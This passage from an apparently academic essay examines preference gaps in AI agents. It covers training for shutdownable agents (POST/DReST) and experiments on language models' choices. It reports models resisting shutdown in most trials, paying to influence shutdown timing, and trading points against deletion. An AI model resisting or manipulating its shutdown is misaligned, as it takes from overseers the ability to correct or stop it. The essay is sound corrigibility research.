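The argument is convincing for an agent that always maximizes one function, but less so for one that was only trained by optimization. Training favours whatever behaviour earns reward, and the reward for approved swaps described above favours behaving like a veto committee.

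As a remedy, Wang suggests giving one agent several reward models with slightly different weights. The agent prefers an option only if all the models score it higher, and is indifferent only if they all score the two options equally. If their rankings differ, the agent reports a hard choice. The design is a veto committee with a range of exchange rates, so it can pass the sweetening test. Wang describes it only as a concept and hasn't tested it.

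The agent still needs some way to act when its models disagree. Wang considers asking a person, picking at random, and letting the agent revise its own objectives. Asking a person may be too slow in a moving car, and letting an agent change its objectives could lead it towards goals that people don't share. A veto committee can also keep what it already holds.

Drago and colleagues propose a way to learn preference gaps from people. Someone comparing two examples of an agent's behaviour can prefer either one, call them equivalent, or call them incomparable. The method fits several scores to each example instead of one. The model should predict a preference for an example that is far better on every score, and "incomparable" if each example is far better on a different score.

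This makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues proved that with two or more scores, no model that makes these predictions can have a convex loss function, so a solution with no better ones nearby may not be the best overall. Their method also requires the designer to choose the number of scores in advance. The smallest number that works is the order dimension, which can be hard to find. The resulting scores lead to a set of policies, none of which beats another on every score, so someone still has to choose which one the agent will follow.

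### Training an agent not to rank shutdown times

Thornley's design for AI systems that people can shut down relies on preferential gaps. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method meant to give such systems *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens in a run until the agent shuts down. An agent with POST can prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

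For an agent that collects coins, these preferences have the same structure as those over the four pizzas. The agent prefers two coins to one when both runs are short or both are long, but it doesn't rank any short run against any long run. The unranked pairs are therefore gaps, not ties.

Real agents can rarely choose exactly when they will shut down, but they may be able to change the probability of shutting down at a given time. Thornley and colleagues argue that a competent agent won't give anything up to make one outcome more likely than another if it has no preference between them. In their example, an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose a customer's flavour. A customer with no preference between the flavours won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel.

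Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, gave language models a choice of this kind. A person is going to shut the model down, and the model can influence when:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Coins if early | Coins if late | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 90% | 21 | 46 | 23.5 |
| Influence the person | 25% | 8 | 30 | 24.5 |

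An agent that maximizes expected coins will influence the person, because doing so makes a late shutdown more likely, and a late shutdown is worth more. If the agent doesn't rank shutdown times, it will leave the person alone, because influencing them means fewer coins whether the shutdown comes early or late.

### The DReST reward

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley and colleagues use a reward called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST. The agent plays a series of rounds that look identical to it, and it earns less for repeating a length that it has already chosen. In round i, a coin of value c earns

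λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1
- a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length
- k is the number of lengths available
- m is the greatest total value of coins that the agent could collect in a run of that length.

An example series has two rounds, with λ = 0.9. In each round, the agent can make a short run and collect a coin worth 2, or press a button that delays the shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. Each coin is the most valuable one available for its run length, so c/m is 1 in both cases.

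The agent earns 1 in the first round, whichever length it chooses. If it repeats that length in the second round, it earns 0.9^(1 − ½), or about 0.949. If it changes length, it earns 0.9^(0 − ½), or about 1.054.

The agent can't see or remember what it chose before, so it can't alternate on purpose. All it can do is choose the long run with some probability p in each round. The chance that its two choices differ is then 2p(1 − p), and its expected total is about

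1.949 + 0.105 × 2p(1 − p).

Always choosing the same length gives 1.949, while choosing each length half the time gives 2.001, the maximum. The agent should still take the best coin in each run, since any other coin would reduce c/m. Thornley and colleagues proved that in any series of two or more rounds, the best policy is to choose each length equally often and collect as much as possible in each.

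The DReST reward is itself a single number. Because it depends on the agent's earlier choices as well as the coins in the current run, it can train an agent not to rank the runs.

Two measures show how well the training works. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

where the sum runs over all lengths l. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 if the agent chooses one length 90 percent of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. *Usefulness* is the average fraction of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. An agent that always makes the long run and takes its best coin has a usefulness of 1 and a neutrality of 0.

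### Results in gridworlds and language models

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST on very simple agents in gridworlds, which are small mazes made of squares. They trained each agent in only one maze. In their main example, DReST agents reached a neutrality of 0.99, compared with 0.20 for agents trained with an ordinary coin reward. Usefulness was 0.90 with DReST and 0.94 without it.

To use the formula, developers must know m, the most an agent could achieve in a run of each length, which is hard for complicated tasks. Thornley and colleagues therefore left m out in another test. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one run's coin was worth anything from a tenth to ten times as much as the other's. But an agent with a neutrality of 0.5 could still be choosing one length 89 percent of the time.

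Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 mazes and tested them on 200 variants of layouts that they had not used in training. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and trained five agents with each combination of algorithm and reward:

| Training | Usefulness in new mazes | Neutrality in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
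| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were more useful in the new mazes as well as more neutral. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training mazes too closely.

The first version of the study, from April 2026, also included an experiment in which a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, was trained on written descriptions of similar choices. The long run always offered the more valuable coin. After training with the ordinary reward, the model chose the long run in all 1,000 test questions. After DReST training, it chose the long run 436 times and the short run 564 times. An agent indifferent to length itself would have taken the more valuable coin, so this result is evidence of a gap in the model's preferences.

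When Cullen and colleagues gave these models 100 choices about influencing the person in charge, the ordinary model chose to influence that person 91 percent of the time and the DReST model 47 percent. The wording may have affected the answers, because in the published example the option to influence the person includes the words "maximise expected value".

A revised version from July 2026 uses two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Cullen and colleagues trained them on 2,048 questions, each offering a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. They then tested the models on 500 questions about different kinds of tasks. They used another 500 questions to test whether the models would change their chances of an early or late shutdown when doing so raised the expected score but lowered the score for each shutdown time, as in the example with 21 and 46 coins. None of the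 training questions had involved influencing shutdown.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Neutrality | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of questions where influencing was the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

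Both trained models had a usefulness of 1.000. Training on choices between outcomes that were certain therefore carried over only partly to choices about odds. According to Thornley's argument, the agent will never give anything up to influence shutdown. A model that sampled its answers from these probabilities would still do so in 23 to 30 percent of cases.

In further tests, Qwen roughly followed the intended pattern. It favoured influencing shutdown when this raised the score for every shutdown time, was close to evenly split when it left those scores unchanged, and leaned against it when it lowered them. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so raised every score, so it may have learned partly to avoid that kind of answer.

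### Random choice instead of a veto

We can read POST as the unanimous preferences of a committee with one member for each possible shutdown time. Each member prefers to shut down at its own time, ranks runs of that length by their coins, and treats all other runs as equally bad. The early-shutdown and late-shutdown members disagree about every choice between a short run and a long one, so the committee leaves those pairs unranked.

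The trained agents behave differently when they lack a preference. Cullen and colleagues define a lack of preference as choosing at random. They considered defining it as keeping the status quo, as Bewley and Wentworth do, but some choices have no status quo. They also use the random-choice definition to argue that agents won't give anything up to influence shutdown.

An agent that applied this training to swaps would trade a short run for a long one about half the time, contrary to the veto rule's prediction. When the results are certain, its behaviour matches the random-member rule, under which a shutdown time is chosen at random and the member for that time picks its favourite run. Such an agent would also be vulnerable to Chang's money pump unless it remembered what it had turned down, which DReST doesn't train it to do.

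When results are uncertain, the DReST target differs from both rules. Suppose influencing the person in charge would cut the chance of early shutdown from 90 to 25 percent, and also raise the coins from 21 to 25 if shutdown is early and from 46 to 50 if it is late. The veto committee would refuse if its member for early shutdown cared mainly about the timing. An agent that satisfies POST and takes its shutdown odds as given would accept, because it gets more coins either way. Thornley and colleagues therefore need to assume further that for every way to resist shutdown, there is a way to allow it that is at least as good for each possible shutdown time and better for at least one.

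A veto committee also rejects any change that makes one member worse off, however much the others gain. According to Cullen and colleagues, POST and some additional conditions imply that an agent facing uncertain shutdown adds up its expected utilities for the different shutdown times. If utility is the number of coins, this agent would accept one fewer coin if shut down early in exchange for ten more if shut down late. The committee member representing the early-shutdown case would veto that trade. The trained agent is thus meant to have preferential gaps between runs of different lengths, but to act much like an ordinary maximizer when it can't affect its shutdown.

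### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that POST makes agents much less useful. He compares a POST agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would be better off with the money. That person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Likewise, a POST agent does its best for each possible run length, but ignores that it could achieve more by choosing a longer run.

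If a short run offers 2 coins and a long run offers 100, an agent that chooses each half the time collects 51 on average, while an ordinary maximizer collects 100. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable, but the usefulness score doesn't reflect this because it compares each run only with others of the same length.

Cullen and colleagues chose this score because they want to train agents that have no preference about when they shut down, and an agent that reliably takes the longer run to get more coins has such a preference. The loss might also be smaller in practice if people largely determine when an agent shuts down. Still, Thorstad is right that a high usefulness score doesn't show that an agent gets as much done as an ordinary one, and Cullen and colleagues say they haven't yet tested whether it does.

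Whether the drawback is worth accepting depends partly on how often ordinary agents would resist shutdown. Thorstad considers the evidence for dangerous resistance weak. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models on maths problems, and the three most capable resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 percent or less in two of those three, but only to 72 percent in the third.

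Benavoli and colleagues approach shutdown by having a robot learn a person's preferences from that person's choices. In their model, each option combines an instruction to shut down or keep running with some other act. The person's preferences about shutdown and about the act must be independent of each other. The robot tries to satisfy the person's preferences, so any preference gaps it respects come from that person. DReST instead trains the same gap about shutdown into every agent.

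Thornley and colleagues intend that gap as a safeguard in case an agent learns the wrong goals. They expect the gap to be easier to train than good goals, because developers can easily observe how long a run lasts and so reward the agent accurately. But the same problems that cause agents to learn the wrong goals could also prevent them from learning the gap reliably. Cullen and colleagues plan to compare how well POST and other safety conditions carry over to new situations.

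## Do language models choose as a veto committee would?

Experiments on language models give no good evidence of vetoes, partly because they seldom give a model an option it already holds and could keep. They do show that many models make choices that no single ranking explains, and that models often decline to choose when the question allows it. Incomplete preferences could produce either result, but each has other possible explanations.

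### Choices that no single ranking explains

The most detailed evidence comes from Chawla and colleagues, who asked seven open-weight language models (models that anyone can download) to choose between pairs of items. These were fairly small models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each of the four tasks had 50 items and so 1,225 pairs:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should hit
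- which of two US cities has more inhabitants
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life

Every pair appeared in four wordings and in both orders, with random letters as labels, and each model answered each version repeatedly.

Suppose a model has one ranking and makes random errors when it applies it. If it picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at least as often as it does either of those things, because A and C are further apart in the ranking. With p for the rate at which the first item wins,

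p(A, C) ≥ max[p(A, B), p(B, C)].

This condition is called *strong stochastic transitivity*. Chawla and colleagues measured how far each model's choices fell short of it, averaged over all sets of three items.

Some shortfall will appear by chance, so they simulated how much to expect. They scored each item by its average win rate against all the others, then fitted the best curve relating an item's lead in score to its chance of winning, with the constraint that the chance never falls as the lead grows. They simulated 1,000 sets of choices from that curve. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones. This was still true when they analysed each wording and each order separately, so the result doesn't come from mixing different prompts.

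One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

The test rules out a single ranking with independent noise of the same kind on every item, but not a single ranking with noise that depends on the pair. For example, a model might choose reliably between two old men who differ only in whether they are crossing legally, but erratically between an athlete and an executive. Chawla and colleagues list such correlated noise among the explanations they haven't excluded.

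### How many rankings does a model need?

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a description in which each language model has up to five rankings. For each choice, the model draws ranking k with probability πₖ. It then tosses a fair coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise follows the scores θ in that ranking. The chance that it picks item i over item j is

Σ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ))],

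where the sum runs over the rankings.

A ranking that the model almost never draws shouldn't count as much as one that it draws half the time. They therefore report an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ πₖ log πₖ). Two equally likely rankings count as 2, while two with a 90:10 split count as about 1.4.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
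| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

\* The fitting procedure did not converge well.

In 19 of the 28 cases, the best description clearly has more than one ranking. The exact number of rankings is less certain, particularly when it is close to the limit of five. When Chawla and colleagues simulated choices from known rankings, their method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

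Extra rankings could just fit noise, so Chawla and colleagues also tested the description on pairs left out of the fitting. It usually predicted the choices on those pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. The improvement was greatest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

The cases with a single ranking are harder to interpret. Gemma 4 31B has an effective number of 1.00 for moral dilemmas, half-lives and cities, yet its choices fail the transitivity test in all three. OLMo 3 7B has one ranking for half-lives, yet its excess shortfall there is the fifth-largest of the 27 that Chawla and colleagues list. If the fitted description is right, several hidden rankings can't have caused these failures. Noise that depends on the pair is a more likely cause, and it may also explain some of the failures in the other cases.

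Having several rankings also doesn't mean having several values. City populations are a matter of fact, but it takes about three rankings to describe DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about them. Denver is the 19th-largest US city. In the ranking that the model uses most often, Denver is 41st, and in two others it is third, nearly level with New York. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. Since a model can have conflicting rankings even on a factual question, a second ranking of jokes or pedestrians isn't enough to show a second drive.

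The moral dilemmas are the best evidence for distinct values, because people's answers to them also split. The effective number of rankings in the human choices is 2.57. The main ranking accounts for 59 percent of the choices and protects children and pregnant women, while a second accounts for 26 percent and protects doctors, executives and people who obey the law. Gemma 4 31B follows a ranking much like the first. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models acquire several rankings because they learn from millions of authors and many paid raters who disagree.

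### Random members instead of vetoes

In the fitted description, one ranking is drawn at random for each choice and, apart from noise, determines it alone. This is the random-member rule, with some members more likely to be drawn than others.

The rule can easily produce cycles. If an agent draws each of the three pizza rankings in Condorcet's cycle a third of the time, it will pick pepperoni over mushroom, mushroom over olive, and olive over pepperoni two times in three each. An agent with a single noisy ranking and the same first two rates would pick pepperoni over olive at least two times in three, but this agent does so only one time in three.

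A cycle of accepted swaps would rule out a veto committee, but Chawla and colleagues did not offer the models swaps. The models had to choose without already holding an option, and the veto rule does not determine a choice in that case.

The committee might treat the option listed first in the prompt as the one it already holds. It would then pick the first option in every pair it can't rank, which could create a cycle if each pair always appeared in the same order. For example, it would pick a small pepperoni listed before a small mushroom, and a small mushroom listed before a large pepperoni, but it would always pick the large pepperoni over the small one. Reversing the order would reverse the first two choices, so over both orders the committee would pick each option in those pairs half the time, and neither would have a majority. GPT-OSS 20B strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman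 over the athlete across both orders, so a habit of keeping the first option doesn't explain its cycle.

#### Why forced choices can't reveal a gap

Two hypothetical agents choose between the four pizzas. The first has two complete rankings, one with both pepperoni pizzas at the top and one with both mushroom pizzas at the top, and picks one of the rankings at random for each choice. The second has the pizza committee's preferences and tosses a coin whenever it has no preference. Models trained with DReST do roughly this when choosing between shutdown times.

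Both agents always pick the large pizza over the small one with the same topping, and pick pepperoni over mushroom half the time, whatever the sizes. They choose at the same rates, although the first agent ranks every pair each time it chooses and the second leaves four pairs unranked.

Both agents also fail the transitivity test, though neither has a cycle. They always pick a large pepperoni over a small one, and they pick a small pepperoni over a small mushroom half the time. An agent with one noisy ranking that made these choices would always pick the large pepperoni over the small mushroom, but these two do so only half the time. The failures that Chawla and colleagues found could therefore come from gaps, several complete rankings, or both.

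Longer conversations might show whether a model draws one ranking at the start and keeps it or tosses a coin for each question. If it keeps one ranking, its answers to several questions about pepperoni and mushroom should agree, whereas separate coin tosses would agree only by chance. Chawla and colleagues asked about one pair at a time.

Their procedure may also have removed some relevant evidence. They note that language models often refuse to choose, particularly in hard ethical cases, or say they are picking at random. The procedure dropped refusals that named neither option, and the fitted description treats random picks as noise. An agent with a gap in its preferences might well answer in these ways, but so might a model trained not to rank people's lives.

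### Two other measures of completeness

Some studies report that language models have nearly complete preferences, but these studies measure different things and call them all completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treated decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent can have either without the other.

An agent can have complete preferences without being decisive, because it may be indifferent between options. An agent with a preferential gap between two pizzas could still look decisive if it always picked the one whose name comes first in the alphabet.

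Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measure whether a model answers from the menu. They asked twelve models to choose between investments, each with an expected return and a level of risk. A typical question offers a return of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percent, or a return of 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percent, and asks for the letter A or B. The completeness score is the total probability that the model gives to the letters on the menu:

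C = P("A") + P("B").

A model that gives each letter a probability of one half gets a perfect score, whether it is indifferent, undecided or guessing. The score falls only when the model is likely to write something else, such as "It depends". So a model that follows the instruction to choose scores higher than one that gives the kind of answer that might reveal a gap in its preferences.

Two other results from the same experiment bear more directly on gaps. The models ranked investments almost perfectly consistently, with few or no cycles. This contrasts with the failures that Chawla and colleagues found, perhaps because two numbers are easier to combine into one ranking than the features of a joke or a pedestrian. Also, adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one already on the menu could change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two over the other.

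A utility maximizer would ignore the third investment, but an agent with a gap might not. In Gerasimou's model of choice with incomplete preferences, an agent that can't rank two options picks the one it prefers to some other option on the menu. Adding a slightly worse version of one investment should therefore make the agent choose the original. The shift would support this explanation only if it favoured whichever investment beats the added one, and reversed when the added one was a worse version of the other investment. Buchanan and Foster also found that moving an option to another position could change the value a model gave it, so some of the effect may come from the layout of the menu.

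### What happens when models may decline to choose?

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then in 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions. Each test had one version in which the model had to pick a side and another in which it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

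When they could give a neutral answer, many models stopped choosing between the options. On the abstract comparisons, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48 to 100 percent across models. The models differed more on the dilemmas, where Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly still picked an action, while versions of Mistral 3 8B nearly always gave neutral answers.

These answers show that a forced choice can make a model look much more opinionated than it otherwise would, but they don't establish that its preferences are incomplete. "Equal Preference" is, on its face, a report of indifference, which is a complete preference. "Depends" is a reasonable reply to a general question about truthfulness and privacy, because the better choice depends on the facts. In the dilemmas, where the model has most of the facts, "Depends" is closer to a sign of a gap, but a cautious style of answering would produce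 the same word.

Mahajan and colleagues also checked whether each model's abstract ranking of the 16 values matched the ranking implied by its forced choices in the dilemmas. The match improved for most models when they left out the abstract comparisons that a model had declined to make. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The declined comparisons had mostly added noise to the ranking.

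We would expect that if the model had no preference between those values, but also if it had a very weak preference or was indifferent. When the models could also decline in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few choices remained to form a ranking.

The sweetening test would help tell these cases apart. If a model answers "Equal Preference" to a dilemma, an experimenter could make one action slightly better, for instance by having it protect one more person's private records, and check whether the model still declines to choose. Mahajan and colleagues varied the answers available to the models, but not the quality of the actions.

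#### Can models recognize a gap in someone else's preferences?

An option to decline is useful only if models use it appropriately. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested this in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, using imaginary people's preferences rather than the models' own. They gave four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B) lists of these preferences and asked questions about them. Only some of the questions had an answer that followed from the list.

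The models did much worse when the information given didn't determine an answer, and in several settings they were almost always wrong. They tended to make an assumption to reach an answer. For example, knowing only that someone ranks four books from A (best) to D (worst) doesn't tell us whether they would rather have both A and D or both B and C. In cases like this, all four models nearly always chose the set containing the best single item, even when that set had only one item and the other had 20.

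The models made different mistakes when the list contained only some comparisons between items. To find out whether the person prefers A to D, a model had to look for a chain such as A over B, B over C and C over D. Claude and Gemini often gave a definite answer when there was no chain. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS often stopped looking too early and reported that two items were incomparable when a chain connected them.

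Adding an explicit "not enough information" option helped Gemini identify cases where information was missing, but it also led Claude to pick that option when the answer did follow from the list.

These are errors in reasoning about other people's preferences, so they don't show whether the models' own preferences have gaps. But they do make it harder to trust a model's reports about its own preferences. A model that overlooks gaps in a written list may also overlook its own, and one that overuses the option to decline may report gaps it doesn't have. The errors also matter when an AI system acts on someone's behalf, because it may trade away something the person would have refused to give up.

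### Do models respond to higher stakes?

Another way to look for a gap is to make one option steadily better or worse and see whether the model's choice changes. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck did this in *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) with eight models and six kinds of consequence. In each game, the model picked the number 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown, more human oversight or less computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In the sixth, picking 2 instead earned the model some free time. Each model played 50 times at each level.

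With eight models and six consequences, there were 48 combinations:

| Response to the level of the penalty or reward | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large and gradual change | 1 | 2.1% |
| Clear change, usually at a threshold | 4 | 8.3% |
| Detectable but weak or erratic change | 17 | 35.4% |
| No trade-off | 26 | 54.2% |

The prompt told the model that its goal was to pick the number that maximizes its points, and a model that picks 3 at every level of penalty is following that instruction. This is a simpler explanation for the last row than that models often can't compare points with consequences for themselves. If the model's choices did reflect a preference, it would be a strict preference for the points, not a gap in its preferences. The prompt also required a single digit as the answer, so no model could decline to choose.

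If a model had a gap in its preferences, with no preference between the points and avoiding the penalty, and so picked at random, it would take the points at a middling rate that barely changed as the penalty grew. GPT-3.5 Turbo comes close to this in the free-time game. The fitted curve implies that it picked 3 in between 30 and 45 percent of games, however much free time it was offered for picking 2. But a model that typed one of the three digits at random would pick 3 a third of the time, so simple noise explains this result at least as well.

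In some other cases, a model seems to have reacted to the topic rather than the stakes. At level 0, picking 3 carried no penalty, but according to the fitted curve for shutdown, GPT-4o still picked it in only about one game in ten. It may have misread the scale, or the mention of a shutdown alone may have led it to avoid 3.

The clearest responses are evidence against preference gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the three points when the risk of deletion was 4 or less and gave them up when it was 5 or more. Claude Opus 4.1 gave them up whenever the risk was above 0. Both models behaved as if they could compare points with deletion and Opus 4.1 put more weight on avoiding it. However, Opus 4.1 gave the same answer at every level of shutdown, so its choices about deletion did not predict its other choices.

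Mikaelson and colleagues also considered whether models avoid shutdown only because it would stop them earning points later. They ran the games again and told the models that this was the final round, which should remove that motive. The resulting changes in the models' choices did not fit a purely strategic explanation. It remains unclear what the models were responding to, and a committee with one member for points and another for survival is only one possible explanation.

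### Do models favour the status quo?

Studies of status quo bias in language models should be relevant to the veto rule, but their findings conflict even on the direction of the bias. Jhang (2026) reviews two of them in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Simon Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models and found that, on average, the models preferred change. John Horton and colleagues found a preference for the status quo.

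Part of the disagreement may come from the prompts. A question can describe one option as the current arrangement, tick it in advance, or hint that somebody recommends it, and many prompts do several of these at once. Jhang separates the three in a set of 32 everyday decisions, and asks for the probability of choosing a given option rather than for a single choice. The separation matters for vetoes because only describing an option as the current arrangement resembles giving the model a holding. A model that follows a ticked box or a recommendation is deferring to whoever wrote the question rather than protecting something it has.

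In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 30 biases of judgement, including status quo bias. They compared each model's answers to questions with and without a detail designed to trigger a bias. On a scale from 0 to 100 percent, the trigger moved the average answer by −4.3 points in GPT-4o-mini, −7.7 in Llama 3.3 70B and −2.7 in Qwen 2.5 72B. These averages can't serve as an effect size for status quo bias, because they combine it with unrelated effects, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, and because opposite shifts can cancel out.

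Their results on the position of an option are more useful, because position can easily pass for attachment to the status quo:

| | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the first answer in a survey question (36.8% expected by chance) | 79.0% | 77.1% | 77.6% |
| Let the order decide which of two texts was better | 30.0% | 56.0% | 66.0% |

If an experimenter always listed the model's current holding first, these habits alone would make the model seem to refuse most trades. In the second row, the model's judgement changed when the two texts swapped places, much as a committee's choice changes when its holding does, but the model held neither text.

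Moral dilemmas raise a similar problem with inaction. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models favour doing nothing over acting more strongly than people do. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. A veto committee would also do nothing when its members disagree, but its choice would not depend on whether the question was "Should I stop?" or "Should I continue?", so a habit of saying "no" better explains the models whose advice did. A veto and a general rule against causing harm would explain the remaining inaction equally well, since these dilemmas don't reverse which outcome is already in place.

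### Copying people or keeping what is held

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about people who keep what they have, probably including studies of mugs, chocolate bars and inherited investments. A model that chooses to keep its mug in a similar question may therefore be repeating a pattern from its training text.

*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) shows how readily models copy preferences of this kind. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B were told about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. Some sessions included reports that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and others the reverse. The models then chose between a fixed sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances. They took the fixed sum more often when it was in the currency people reportedly preferred (Cohen's d = 0.61, a medium effect). The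 effect weakened when the fixed sum was worth only half as much as the lottery.

In a second experiment, the reports described people who preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the two currencies had equal value. The models still favoured Tenits, so they had copied a preference that those people might not have had.

Yechiam and Tarabeih found the same with loss aversion. They gave the models summaries of three scientific reviews, which estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as gains. The higher the estimate, the more loss-averse the models' own choices were, although the research described loss aversion as a bias.

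A model that had only learned to imitate loss-averse people could give the same four answers as the committee of pizza lovers. Yechiam and Tarabeih studied copying from the prompt, so we are inferring that models copy status quo bias from their training text in the same way. But this is plausible enough that any test for vetoes should allow for it.

One precaution is to use invented goods that have no history of human choices. Another is to vary the prompt's description of other people's choices. If a model refuses to swap when told that most owners keep their item, but swaps when told that most owners trade, it is copying the majority. A committee with fixed drives should refuse in both cases, unless one of its drives is to do what other people do. An imitated habit could also be stable enough to guide an agent's behaviour, but we expect it to appear mainly in situations that resemble the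 human examples.

None of the experiments described here gave a language model something to keep and then offered it swaps in both directions, with an improved version of each option. Mahajan and colleagues let models decline but didn't improve the options. Mikaelson and colleagues varied the stakes but gave the models nothing to keep and no way to decline. Combining these designs would require little new material. An experimenter could start with a dilemma in which a model answers "Depends", have the model begin one of the two actions, and then offer it a slightly better version of each. Repeating this in sessions where the model begins with the other action would complete the same set of four offers as with the pizzas.
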